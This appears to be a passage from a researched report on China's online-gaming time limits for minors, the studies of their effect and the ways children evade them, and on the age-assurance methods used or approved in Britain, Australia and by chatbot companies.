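Chinese game checks, like self-declared ages, fail mainly because children evade them, but a false birth date is not enough. A child needs an adult's details and, if the game scans faces, the adult must be there too. How well the checks work therefore depends largely on whether the family wants to enforce them.

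The permanent code could help to detect borrowed identities, since every account opened with the same grandparent's details carries the same code. But the official answers set no limit on how many times one identity number may pass the check, and they allow several accounts per person as long as the company adds up the playing time. If accounts registered to a 68-year-old are active in three games until midnight, the player might be a child or the 68-year-old. To find out, the company would have to scan the player's face again during play, which would inconvenience many adults and would still fail whenever the grandparent agreed to look at the camera.

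## China's time limits for minors and what they changed

China capped the time that minors could spend on online games in November 2019 and tightened the cap sharply in September 2021. Both rules bind the game companies. Players themselves have no duties under the 2019 notice, as the legal scholar Leon Xiao, in *People’s Republic of China Legal Update*, pointed out. The National Press and Publication Administration's *Notice of the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio and Television* (2021) imposes its time limits on companies too. The limits cover everyone under 18:

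| | From November 1, 2019 | From September 1, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 90 minutes a day | None |
| Friday | 90 minutes | 8 to 9 p.m. |
| Saturday and Sunday | 90 minutes a day, or 3 hours if weekends count as holidays | 8 to 9 p.m. |
| Public holidays | 3 hours a day | 8 to 9 p.m. |
| Night | None from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. | None |
| Trial play without registering | Under an hour, once every 15 days on each device | None |
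| Legal maximum in an ordinary week | 10.5 or 13.5 hours | 3 hours |

Researchers differ on whether the 2019 notice treated weekends as holidays. Xiao counts them as holidays, while other accounts mention only public holidays. On either reading, the 2021 rule cut the legal maximum by more than 70%, to three hours a week, or about 26 minutes a day. School vacations barely change that. For the 2025 winter break, Tencent allowed minors 15 hours over 32 days, or 28 minutes a day, according to TechNode's *Tencent limits minors to 15 hours of gaming during 2025 winter break* (2025).

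The 2019 notice also capped spending. Games could not charge children under 8, and could charge those aged 8 to 15 at most 200 yuan (about $28) a month and those aged 16 and 17 at most 400 yuan a month.

*Restricting Video Games in China*, a 2025 working paper by the economist Zhejian Wang, describes the automatic cut-off. When a minor's account reaches its limit, the company's software logs it out and blocks further logins until the next permitted period. The 2019 rule required each company to count its own players' minutes, so a child who had used up 90 minutes in one company's game could presumably move to another's. Under the 2021 rule, the company needs only the player's birth date and the current time. Switching games doesn't give the child more time, because the permitted hour is the same for every game. Neither rule covers offline games or older consoles.

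### What the industry reported

Tencent reported the largest drop. It told investors that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. GamesIndustry.biz quoted the same results as showing that minors' share of spending fell from 4.8% to 1.1%.

These figures are good evidence that Tencent enforced the new hours on accounts it had classified as minors', but much weaker evidence about children's gaming, because some children may have moved to a parent's account.

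In November 2022, a government-run industry group declared that minors' gaming addiction had been "basically resolved", according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022). It reported that more than 75% of young gamers now played for less than three hours a week. But that share had already been about 68% in 2021, by the figures Wang cites, so it had risen by less than eight points. The figure also implies that about a quarter still played for at least three hours, the most the law allows in an ordinary week, though some of that play may have been offline and therefore legal. A count of hours can't show whether anyone has stopped being addicted.

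### A study of seven billion hours of play

Zendle and colleagues examined a much wider range of games, using records from Unity Technologies, whose software many developers use to build games and track playtime. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play in China, in the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after November 1, 2019. The researchers counted play as heavy in a given week if a player's profile showed more than four hours a day on six days.

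On average, 0.77% of profiles played heavily in a week before the rule and 0.88% after it. The odds of heavy play after the rule were 1.14 times the odds before it. In their preregistered plan, the researchers had set a doubling of the odds as the smallest increase they would treat as practically important. The equivalent reduction is a halving. They therefore concluded that heavy play had neither fallen nor meaningfully risen. Over the same weeks, heavy play rose by more in Belgium, Poland, Russia, Sweden and Ukraine than in China.

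The records contain no ages, however, and this greatly weakens the test. Suppose that minors held 20% of the heavily played accounts before the rule, and that the rule then worked so well that every one of them stopped playing heavily. The share of heavy players would fall only to:

0.77% × 0.8 ≈ 0.62%

That is an odds ratio of about 0.80, so even complete success would have fallen well short of the researchers' threshold of 0.5. Complete success would have reached it only if minors held about half of the heavily played accounts, and their true share was probably below 20%. If it matched their 6.4% share of playing time at Tencent, complete success would have produced an odds ratio of 0.94. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a change that small, since the odds ratios between individual weeks before and after the rule ranged from 0.61 to 1.68.

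Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that data from adults could be masking an effect on minors, but they still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data can't support that much confidence. The data rule out a large fall in heavy play among players of all ages, but there was little reason to expect one when the rule covered only minors.

The study also measured the rule's effect very early. Companies had until the end of 2019 to verify existing players, so almost nine of the 11 weeks it covered after November 1 fell within the grace period. The national verification system did not exist yet either.

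At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers repeated the analysis around the stricter rule of September 2021. Heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59%, and average play rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week. This analysis avoids the grace period, but the data still don't include players' ages. The 11 weeks before September included the summer vacation, when children have the most time to play, so their play would probably have dropped in September even without a new rule. Both figures rose anyway, which suggests that children's play has little effect on them.

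A second analysis followed 10,000 profiles through the 2019 change. After adjusting for players' tendency to lose interest in a game over time, the researchers found that these profiles became somewhat more likely to play heavily, with an odds ratio of 1.25. But the sample included only profiles that had played in all 22 weeks, so it excluded any child who gave up gaming because of the rule.

### A comparison of 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds

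Wang's study has far fewer participants, but it includes their ages. It uses the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey by Peking University, to compare people aged 16 and 17, whom the 2021 rule covers, with people aged 18 and 19, whom it does not. The method is called difference-in-differences:

**effect = (minors in 2022 − minors in 2020) − (adults in 2022 − adults in 2020)**

The subtraction removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a popular new game or a general rise in phone use. The 2019 rule was already in force in 2020, so the result measures the effect of tightening the limits rather than of having limits at all.

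Among high-school students, internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day relative to the adults, or 21% of the earlier average of 259 minutes. The share who played any games fell by 10 to 11 percentage points from 58%. The share who played daily fell by 8 to 9 points from 24%, though that estimate is less certain. When Wang included people of the same ages who were not in high school, internet use still fell, but the change in the share playing any games was small and statistically insignificant.

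The published version, by Wang (2026) in the *Journal of Development Economics*, describes the results as "substantial but incomplete compliance". That seems fair, although the 56 minutes may be too high. Wang's working paper estimates that a typical high-school student played for about 74 minutes a day under the 2019 rule and could play for 26 under the new one, so even full compliance would have cut gaming by only about 48 minutes. Either the students also spent less time on other things online, or the survey overstates the change.

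The survey relies on the students' own reports, and the rule gave minors, but not adults, a new reason to understate their gaming. The subtraction does not remove any resulting bias, whereas random reporting errors would only make the estimate less precise. The figure for total internet use is probably less affected, because no rule forbade teenagers to be online.

Both surveys also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. Comparing students at the same stage of school reduces this problem, since 17- and 18-year-olds would have faced many of the same closures. Wang still warns that the effect may not be as large in normal times.

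In boarding schools, 18-year-olds also cut back on daily gaming compared with 19-year-olds. Wang suggests that the restrictions on younger students also affected their older friends. A team game might have lost half its players at nine o'clock, for example. If so, the rule partly affected the adults in the comparison, and the study understates the rule's effect. The pattern could also mean that something other than the rule was changing in those schools.

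### High compliance, but too many minutes

*Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is based on a survey conducted in December 2021, three months after the stricter rule began. The researchers analyzed 430 student respondents who said they had played online games for at least two hours a day before the rule. They classified about 85% as compliant.

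Xiao, one of Zendle's co-authors, objected to this starting point in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time* (2025). The 2019 rule already limited minors to 90 minutes on an ordinary day, so these students had been exceeding the old limits before the new ones took effect. Xiao argued that the sample consisted of young people who were already getting around the rules, and that its results should not be generalized to all minors.

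Zhou and colleagues responded in 2025 by extending the analysis to all participants, which produced the 93.6% compliance rate. The participants also reported that their average gaming time had fallen from 60.1 to 43.5 minutes a day.

These two results are hard to reconcile, because the rule allows only about 26 minutes a day. Suppose that the compliant 93.6% all used their full allowance. For the overall average to reach 43.5 minutes, the other 6.4% would have had to play for:

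(43.5 − 0.936 × 25.7) ÷ 0.064 ≈ 304 minutes a day

The group's average age was about 11, so it is not believable that the rule-breakers averaged five hours a day. Much of the extra time must have come from children the study counted as compliant.

The definition of compliance probably explains much of this. In the 2024 paper, students counted as violating the rule only if they said they had used a family member's identity or rented an account. A student who played offline games, or an online game whose operator ignored the rule, still counted as compliant. If the 2025 analysis used the same definition, its 93.6% is the share of children who did not admit to either method, and some of them could still have played for more than three hours a week.

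Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the reported minutes may include offline or single-player games. That time would be legal and could account for the whole excess. Poor memory could also contribute, since an 11-year-old would find it hard to estimate a daily average from play that is supposed to happen only three evenings a week.

If all the reported play was online, full compliance would have reduced the average by at least 34 minutes. The reported reduction was 17 minutes, so the rule would have achieved at most about half the required cut. If much of the play was offline, compliance was better, but total gaming still fell by only 28%.

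The time of year may also have influenced the answers, since the students responded in December, during the school term. Some may have compared their current play with their play during the summer vacation just before the rule. In *Potential effects of a gaming restriction policy*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 546 students from a summer vacation through a school term to the winter vacation. Internet use fell during the term and partly recovered in the winter. The researchers list the gaming rule, vacation schedules and growing up as possible reasons for the changes.

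Yang and colleagues avoided this seasonal problem by surveying 459 rural adolescents in September 2021 and again in March and September 2022. Average phone gaming fell from 3.52 to 2.63 hours a week among those a questionnaire had classed as addicted to their phones, and from 2.71 to 2.36 hours among the rest. Both final averages are within the legal limit. But the study had no comparison group and no measurement from before the new rule, which was already in force when the first survey began.

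The fall in addiction scores is even harder to attribute to the rule. The addicted group's average score dropped from 41 to 30, while the other group's rose slightly. A group selected for unusually high scores tends to score lower the next time, because some members' first scores were higher than usual for them.

### Borrowed and rented accounts

Of Zhou's 430 heavy players, 14% said they had used a family member's identity to get around the restriction, and 3% said they had rented an account. Other reports cited by Wang suggest that about a third of minors had used a parent's account. The difference may be partly because children were reluctant to admit it in a questionnaire that reached them through their teachers.

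Evasion also depends on the student's household. In Wang's study, internet use fell by about 89 minutes a day among students from households of four or fewer people, but showed no statistically significant change in larger households. Wang suggests that parents in small households may supervise more closely, or that their children have fewer siblings and relatives whose accounts they can borrow. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but both fit the fact that Chinese identity checks depend on the family's cooperation. In the heavy-player survey, city students' odds of breaking the rule were less than half those of rural students, after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

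Some minors avoid Chinese accounts altogether. Wang's *Restricting Minors’ Online Gaming*, a separate study of the app market, mentions players who change their App Store region to Hong Kong or North America, or use a VPN.

A few months before the stricter rule, Tencent introduced a check for children playing on adults' accounts at night. HKU's *midnight patrol” 「零點巡航」*, a glossary entry that quotes *Beijing Daily*, explains how it worked from July 5, 2021:

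1. Tencent's system looked for accounts registered to adults that had played for longer than a set time at night.
2. It asked the person playing for a face scan.
3. If the person refused or failed the scan, it treated the account as a minor's and logged it out.

An account registered to an adult could now lose its adult privileges if a face check did not show an adult. A *Beijing Daily* headline illustrated the problem of minors playing on adults' accounts with the example of a 60-year-old woman who had apparently defeated five opponents in a game at three in the morning.

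Tencent's system logs 17.84 million children out of its games per day, according to a South China Morning Post article by McSpadden (*Tencent updates system that kicks off 17.84 million kid gamers per day*). That figure alone is poor evidence of how much evasion Tencent caught, because the company also logs out children using their own correctly registered accounts when their time runs out.

Rented accounts need a different check because their owners are strangers to the player. Since the summer of 2024, Tencent has used a feature called Bomb Lock on accounts it suspects are rented. By the 2025 winter break, the feature restricted an account unless the player passed an identity check on the device in use within three minutes. Tencent reported more than eight million uses of the feature by January 2025, according to TechNode.

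The short deadline makes renting accounts harder, because the check has to happen on the renter's phone and the owner may live in another city. But eight million is the number of checks, and some of them must have interrupted adults playing on their own accounts.

Small companies may not check at all. The company in the Xiamen case had built an anti-addiction system but had not really applied it, so minors' accounts still worked after 10 p.m. In June 2023, the Xiamen enforcement unit fined the company 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and its legal representative another 10,000. Zendle and colleagues consider such uneven compliance a plausible reason for their results, since most of the games in their data came from small developers. Heavy players could have moved to those games from Tencent's, where the limits were better enforced.

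### What replaced the games

The Chinese government hoped that children would spend the time freed by the limits on something healthier. Zhou and colleagues asked the heavy players what they did when they wanted to play but could not, and let them choose several answers. Many stayed on screens: 59% said they watched short videos, 51% watched animation or television series, and 23% played other games that had no restrictions. But 38% went out with family or friends, and 36% played sports.

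The 2024 paper's survey can't show that the policy led to more short-video use, although the paper concludes that it did. Students named things they did when they could not play. Many probably watched short videos before the rule too, and nobody asked whether they now watched more.

Wang's comparison of minors with young adults is better suited to this question, and it found no significant change in short-video use. Either high-school students shifted little time to video apps, or the survey missed the shift because it asked only whether they watched at all and whether they watched daily. A student who already watched every day and added another half hour would have given the same answers.

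Data from Apple's App Store in China give only weak evidence that use shifted from games to other apps. Wang had no usage data, so the study tracked the estimated revenue of 791 popular apps instead. After the 2021 rule, revenue from games that Apple rates as suitable for ages 9 and up fell by about 12% relative to non-game apps. Revenue from games in the other age categories showed no statistically significant change. Revenue from book apps rose by about 23%, but the increases for social media, music and entertainment apps were not statistically significant.

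Children probably did not cause all of these changes. Minors accounted for only 4.8% of Tencent's game revenue a year before the rule, so losing all their spending would have reduced the total by less than 5%. Games rated 9 and up may attract more children than most, which would help explain the larger drop. The growth of book apps is harder to attribute to a group with so little money to spend, and the study has no data on who the customers were.

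The time students gained produced no detectable benefits. Wang found no significant increase in study time, exercise or reading, and no improvement in students' class rankings. Sleep fell by about three minutes a night, too little to matter. The published paper also reports no clear gains in physical health and tentative signs that mental well-being declined.

To test the effect on grades more precisely, Wang used the scores of 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou, who all took the same practice examination on January 17, 2022. Students who had turned 18 in September had been free of the limits for most of the autumn, while those still aged 17 had been under them throughout. Each extra month of age past 18 meant another month of unrestricted play, so if less gaming improved grades, the relationship between age and scores should have changed at 18. The published study found no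 robust effect. The working paper had reported modestly lower scores after the restriction ended, but only for some students in areas with high internet coverage.

These tests covered at most about a year of the stricter rule. Students who grow up under it could benefit in ways that a single exam five months later would miss, but no study has shown such a benefit. The results so far are a reason not to count lower screen time as an educational gain.

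### Why the findings differ

Zendle's records and Zhou's survey are compatible, because adults do most of the playing. Suppose that children really did reduce their gaming by 28%, as Zhou's participants reported, and that they accounted for 6.4% of all play. Total play would then fall by:

0.28 × 6.4% ≈ 1.8%

In the data Zendle and colleagues analyzed, average play per account rose by about 7% around the 2019 rule and by 17% around the 2021 rule. Increases that large would have hidden a 1.8% reduction.

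Tencent's figures and the children's reports differ more. The minors' share of play at Tencent fell by 89%, but the children reported only a 28% fall in their own gaming. Some of the gap could come from the different periods and ages covered. The rest presumably reflects play on adults' accounts, on other companies' games and offline, which children might report to a researcher but Tencent would not count as minors' play. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

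The 2021 rule probably did reduce gaming among teenagers in school. Wang's comparison with young adults is the best evidence for this, and reports from younger children also support it. The size of the reduction is much less certain, but it was probably smaller than Tencent's figures suggest, and larger in small households than in big ones. There is little good evidence on whether the 2019 rule reduced gaming, because Zendle's data did not separate minors from other players and the later surveys began after the rule was in force.

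### Youth modes and South Korea's curfew

China has been gentler with short-video apps. In 2019 the apps began to offer a "youth mode", which typically limits viewing to 40 minutes a day, blocks the app at night and shows a restricted selection of videos. A parent usually turns it on and sets a passcode. In November 2024, the internet regulator published guidelines for a wider "minor mode" that links the device, the app store and individual apps, so a family can turn on all the restrictions at once.

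An opt-in mode doesn't require identifying every user, but it works only in families that choose it, and those families may already have supervised their children most closely. The game rule applies by default, so parents who don't want it have to help their child break it.

A platform can put more children in youth mode by enrolling them automatically, but only if it knows their ages. Since September 2021, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has placed users in youth mode if their real-name registration shows they are under 14.

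South Korea tried a compulsory limit earlier. Its 2011 "Cinderella law" banned online game companies from serving anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. Xiao cites research that found the curfew neither reduced adolescents' internet use nor lengthened their sleep. According to Yang and colleagues, internet use reportedly fell only in the first two years. The government abolished the curfew in 2021, the year China adopted its strictest limits.

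The Korean law blocked 42 hours a week, most of which children would have spent asleep, and a player could make up the lost time by starting earlier in the evening. China's 2021 rule blocks 165 of the week's 168 hours, so a child who wants to play more has to evade it or choose a game it does not cover. South Korea's experience is therefore weak evidence that a stricter limit would fail, but it does suggest that a night-time curfew alone has little effect on how long teenagers stay online.

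## How services estimate or verify a user's age

Chinese game companies can read a player's birth date from the player's identity number. Western services usually have no such number, so they estimate the user's age or rely on a record that someone else keeps. A check can wrongly accept a child as old enough (a false acceptance) or turn away someone who is old enough (a false rejection). Making a check stricter usually leads to fewer false acceptances but more false rejections.

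Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* lists seven methods that the regulator considers capable of being highly effective at telling adults from children. The table adds age inference, which Ofcom did not list.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Typical error | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial age estimation | A live image of the face | An estimated age | Misses by two years or more | An older person's face, sometimes a disguise |
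| Photo ID matching | An identity document and a live selfie | A birth date, or yes or no | Rejects people without a document | A forgery, or a lookalike's document |
| Open banking | A login at the user's own bank | Yes or no, from the bank's records | Rejects people without an account | An adult who logs in for the child |
| Credit card check | Card details | Confirmation that the card is valid | Rejects adults without a credit card | A parent's card |
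| Mobile-operator check | A phone number and a texted code | Whether the operator treats the user as an adult | Rejects adults who never proved their age to the operator | A phone in a parent's name |
| Email-based estimation | An email address | A likely age | Rejects adults with new addresses | An adult's address |
| Digital identity service | Approval in an app that checked the user earlier | Yes or no | Repeats any mistake in the earlier check | An adult's unlocked phone |
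| Age inference | Nothing beyond normal use of the service | A guess, which may change over time | Misses children and flags adults | A shared account, or behavior typical of adults |

### Estimating age from a face

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, describes a process with four stages:

1. Software finds the face in the camera image.
2. Liveness detection tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photograph or a replayed video.
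3. A neural network, trained on photographs of people whose ages are known, estimates the person's age.
4. The service compares the estimate with a threshold and lets the person in or asks for more proof.

The software can estimate a person's age without identifying them, and the service doesn't need to keep the image. As with Chinese face scans, a 15-year-old can still pass by handing the phone to an older cousin.

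Because the estimates are imprecise, many services set a threshold, called a challenge age, well above the legal age. If it is 25, anyone who appears younger must prove their age another way, usually with a document. British shops have long used the same rule for alcohol under the name "Challenge 25".

Ofcom found that all but two of the pornography services in its sample that used facial age estimation applied a challenge age. One of the two described its software as a "no threshold model", and the other said its software used several layers of AI instead. Ofcom said that a service without a challenge age should show that its alternative prevents false acceptances equally well.

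### How many 16-year-olds would pass

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of facial age-estimation software. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) calls the failure "ineffectiveness" when young people get through and "inconvenience" when adults have to do a second check.

In the first round of testing, Rijo reports, six algorithms misjudged the ages of 18- to 24-year-olds by 2.3 to 5.1 years on average, depending on the algorithm and the photographs. For children aged 13 to 16, the lowest average error in October 2024 was 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. An average error of two years is therefore a fair assumption for good software.

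Suppose that the estimates form a bell curve around the true age. The standard deviation, which measures the width of the curve, is then about 1.25 times the average error:

1.25 × 2 years = 2.5 years

For someone aged 16 and a half, a threshold of 18 is 1.5 years away, or 0.6 standard deviations. About 27% of the curve lies beyond that point. A threshold of 25 is 3.4 standard deviations away, and almost none of the curve lies beyond it. The same calculation gives the share of adults who would have to do a second check:

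| True age | Result | Threshold of 18 | Threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16½ | Passes as old enough | 27% | 0.03% |
| 20½ | Goes to a second check | 16% | 96% |
| 22½ | Goes to a second check | 4% | 84% |
| 30½ | Goes to a second check | Almost none | 1% |

The 0.03% figure is too low. NIST measures how often people aged 14 to 17 appear to be over 25, and the lowest rate in its May 2026 results was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is more than ten times what the bell curve predicts even for 17-year-olds. Large errors are evidently more common than a bell curve predicts, so the measured rate is the better guide. Of 1,000 16-year-olds, roughly 270 would pass at a threshold of 18 and about 17 at a threshold of 25, if they resemble the whole group that NIST tested.

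Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reported that the best rate was already 4.7% in the first round, when the worst was 35.3%. A service's choice of supplier can therefore matter as much as years of technical progress.

Challenge 25 looks very burdensome in the table because the table concentrates on young adults, while most adults are well over 25. According to Rijo's account of the NIST figures, a challenge age of 25 sent 8.2% of adults to an unnecessary second check with one vendor's software. Raising the challenge age to 31 increased that share to 19.9% but reduced the false acceptance rate from 2.9% to 0.3%. Whether the higher age is worthwhile depends on how easily the additional adults can prove their age.

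It also depends on how strong the second check is. Suppose that 1.7% of 16-year-olds pass the camera, and that 5% of the rest get past the second check with a borrowed document. The total is:

1.7% + (98.3% × 5%) ≈ 6.6%

Most of the false acceptances now come from the second check, and a better camera would hardly reduce them.

Allowing retries also makes the check less effective. If 16-year-olds had an independent 27% chance of passing a threshold of 18 on each attempt, 61% would pass within three attempts. The true figure would be lower because a face that looks young on one attempt will usually look young on the next, but estimates for the same person do vary. When NIST tested the software on one man's daily self-portraits, even the steadiest algorithm's estimates had a standard deviation of more than two years. All six algorithms also overestimated his age by about five years on average.

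### Whose faces the software gets wrong

Accuracy differs widely between groups, which averages don't show. In the first NIST round, every algorithm made larger errors for women than for men. One algorithm judged 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe to be over 25, but 84% of those born in West Africa. With a challenge age of 25, it would have let most of the second group through without a further check.

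Biometric Update reports that these gaps have been shrinking in newer software, but a company still needs the error rates for the people who use its service. Vendors tend to quote the error rate for the group on which their software is most accurate. In Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, for example, a representative of the British vendor Yoti cites an average error of 1.71 years, which applies to white men aged 18 to 30 in fairly high-resolution photographs.

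The test photographs also differ from ordinary selfies. Officials took one set at American immigration offices, against a uniform background and after people had removed their glasses (NIST, 2026). Another set came from webcams at border crossings, and the software does worse on these images, which often have poor lighting or faces turned to one side. People in both sets had little reason to try to look older, whereas some teenagers facing an age check have one.

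Facial estimation can't be as effective as checking an identity document for someone who turns 18 next month, because a face doesn't show an exact birth date. When NIST previewed its first results, Patrick Grother, who leads its biometric testing, said that facial estimation was potentially as effective as checking the birth date on a document, and that may be true for a 12-year-old or a 40-year-old.

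### Documents, banks, phones and email addresses

A method that uses an official record can rely on an exact date of birth, but, as in China, the record may not belong to the person using the device. Photo ID matching is the only one of these methods that checks this every time, by comparing the document's photo with a live image. It fails if the document is a good forgery or the software accepts a sibling who resembles the photo.

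The bank, card and phone checks mostly show that the user has access to something that belongs to an adult. In open banking, the user logs in to a bank account and lets the bank confirm that its customer is over 18. The bank's information and login are both very reliable, but a willing parent can log in for a child in a few seconds. A credit card check works in Britain because lenders issue credit cards only to adults. A debit card proves much less because children can have one. British mobile operators commonly block adult content until the customer proves their age, so an operator can tell a website whether that block is still on. Like a Chinese carrier, the operator can't tell when a child is using a parent's phone.

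Email-based estimation checks where else an email address has been used. An address registered with a mortgage lender or a gas company for ten years probably belongs to an adult. The result is still an estimate, although it draws on records, and outsiders will find it hard to judge because it depends on which databases the vendor can search. The method doesn't work for an adult who opened a new address last week, because there are no records of its use elsewhere.

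A digital identity service checks someone once, perhaps with a passport, and then confirms their age to many websites. Some can do this without revealing the person's name. But if the first check wrongly accepts someone, that person can get into every site that relies on the service.

These methods also produce a different kind of false rejection from facial estimation, which wrongly challenges people who look young. A credit card check will always reject a 45-year-old who has never qualified for a credit card. Offering several methods helps, but each additional method gives a determined child another one to try.

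### What Ofcom requires and what people choose

Ofcom uses four criteria to judge whether a check is "highly effective" at deciding if a user is a child. Technical accuracy is how well the method performs in the laboratory, and robustness is how well it performs in actual use. Reliability means that the method gives consistent results from trustworthy evidence, and fairness means that it avoids bias against particular groups.

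A method on Ofcom's list can still fail these criteria if a company sets it up badly. Ofcom has not included a numerical threshold in the criteria, such as a maximum false acceptance rate. That lets companies adopt new technology, but it also means that "highly effective" is a judgment about a whole process and doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

For its July 2026 report, Ofcom collected data from 32 pornography, social media and dating services. These services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The sample was not representative, but it is an unusual source of data on which methods people complete.

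On the 19 pornography services, facial estimation made up 68% of completed checks between July and November. Email-based estimation, which only five services offered, and mobile-operator checks, which only two offered, accounted for 12% each. Digital identity services made up 2%, although they were available on 12 of the sites. Photo ID, credit cards and banks together made up the remaining 6% or so.

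People seem to prefer methods that are quick and don't require a document. At one company that offered five methods, but not facial estimation, 55% of completed checks used email and 24% used a mobile operator. Another company removed digital identity services after a week because users were abandoning the process. In a separate Ofcom survey of people who had viewed pornography online, eight in ten said they would be uncomfortable using a credit card to prove their age.

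This evidence does not show which method is most accurate. Across the services in the sample, an average of 57.8% of users who completed a check were assessed as over 18 or above the challenge age. The rest included children and adults who looked under 25. Some of those adults may have passed a second check, but Ofcom could not track users between checks. Ofcom also found that many services had no appeals process and only six could supply figures on successful appeals, so nobody knows how many adults these services wrongly turned away.

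Burt (2026), in *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar*, reports that in September 2026 Ofcom was examining whether Pornhub's owner, Aylo, could rely on age checks made by the user's device. As with the American app-store laws, the answer should depend on how the device learned the user's age.

### Inferring age from behavior

Some large social media platforms ask for a birth date and then use a model to try to identify users who lied. The model can use activity such as the accounts a user follows and the videos they watch. This method requires nothing extra from users, so it is convenient for adults and attractive to platforms.

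Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of the models that infer a user's age. Their performance varied, and in some cases they may have failed to identify large numbers of children. Ofcom wants platforms to replace inference or add a listed method, unless they can show with reliable evidence that their model is highly effective.

The difficulty is partly arithmetic. Take 1,000 users, of whom 100 are children, and a model that catches 80% of the children while wrongly flagging 5% of the adults:

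- It flags 80 children and misses 20.
- It also flags 45 of the 900 adults.

Suppose 10% of a platform's users are children, and its age-estimation model is right about 80% of children and 95% of adults. More than a third of the users it flags as children would be adults. If the platform flagged only the clearest cases, it would wrongly flag fewer adults but miss more children. The model's overall accuracy doesn't show how the platform balanced these two errors. In this example the model is right about 93.5% of users, but a model that classified everyone as an adult would be right about 90% and miss every child.

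Age inference needs a history of activity, so it is better suited to finding children who have already got past another check. Ofcom sees inference as having this supporting role in checks at 16, according to VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026).

### Why 16 is harder than 18

Britain plans to bar under-16s from major social media platforms in spring 2027. On October 29, 2026, the regulator Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16*, which accepted four methods that could support such a rule: photo ID matching, digital identity services, bank checks and facial age estimation.

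Ofcom rejected the other three methods from the list for adults because they can show only that someone is over 18. A credit card check, for example, can't distinguish a 17-year-old, who may use the platform, from a 15-year-old, who may not. Platforms could still offer these methods to adults. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ofcom also rejected self-declaration and parental consent.

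People aged 16 and 17 are also less likely than adults to have identity documents. Ofcom estimates that about 94% of them have some photo ID and about 90% have a bank account. The rest might need to obtain a document to use a service that the law allows them to use.

Facial estimation can be wrong by a few years around age 16, so Ofcom suggests backing it up with a second method. With the buffer, most teenagers entitled to an account would still have to show a document, a problem that barely arises with adults. Assuming the same two-year average error as before, a challenge age of 19 would send about 84% of people aged 16 and a half to a second check, and about 73% of those aged 17 and a half. Facial estimation would mainly spare older adults from having to show a document.

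In NIST's tests of children, the best algorithm as of October 2024 had a true positive rate of only 0.57 for ages 13 to 16, according to Biometric Update. Ofcom noted in an earlier consultation that far fewer products can distinguish a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can distinguish children from adults, as Rijo points out.

Some users may not need a new check if the platform already holds accurate information about their age, according to *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* (Jackson, 2026). For example, someone who opened an account 16 years ago and still owns it must be at least 16. Ofcom concedes that no method is "completely robust against circumvention by children" and plans to report on evasion within a year of the ban.

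Before its under-16 rule took effect, the Australian government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which examined more than 60 technologies from 48 companies. The final report, published in 2025, concluded that age assurance could be private and effective, but that no single method suited every situation. The trial showed that the technology works well enough to deploy, but not that estimating age from a camera image can enforce an exact age limit.

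Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported in June 2025 that in early results from the trial, face-scanning software placed school students within 18 months of their true age in 85% of cases. That is better than the two-year average error assumed above. But if the errors followed a bell curve, nearly a third of children aged 15 and a half would still pass as 16, as would about 7% of those aged 14 and a half. Checks at 16 can therefore keep out most younger children but still often fail for those closest to the limit, who are also likely to want an account most.

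### How chatbot companies predict age

Chatbot companies use both inference and verification. OpenAI began introducing age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer accounts in January 2026. Its model estimates age from the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active and patterns of use over time. If the model estimates that the user is probably under 18, or has too little information for a confident estimate, ChatGPT applies its settings for teenagers. An adult given these settings by mistake can restore full access by proving their age to Persona, an identity-checking company, for example with a selfie.

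The model's estimate comes first and determines who has to complete an active check, which most users never do. An adult mistaken for a minor is inconvenienced and has a reason to correct the error, but a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to report it. User complaints will therefore make the model look too strict even when it is missing many children.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in late 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. To check users' ages, it combined its own model with outside tools, including Persona. Anthropic can similarly require proof of age from users once they show signs of being under 18.

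OpenAI's January announcement gave no error rates. A single accuracy figure would have been of little use, as the example of 1,000 users shows. An outside auditor would need the share of minors whom the model treats as adults, broken down by user age and account age, and the share of adults whom it treats as minors. To measure either, someone must first establish the true ages of a sample of users by a stronger method. People who volunteer for that may differ from those who lied about their age, so even a careful audit could miss the users it is most important to find.

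## What happened when Britain, Australia and US states required proof of age

When an age check appears on a site they already use, some people will pass it, some will go elsewhere and some will give up. Laboratory error rates can't measure these responses. Since 2023, Britain, Australia and 25 American states have required proof of age from services with millions of existing users. Each law created a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can learn from by comparing people before and after it, or places with and without it.

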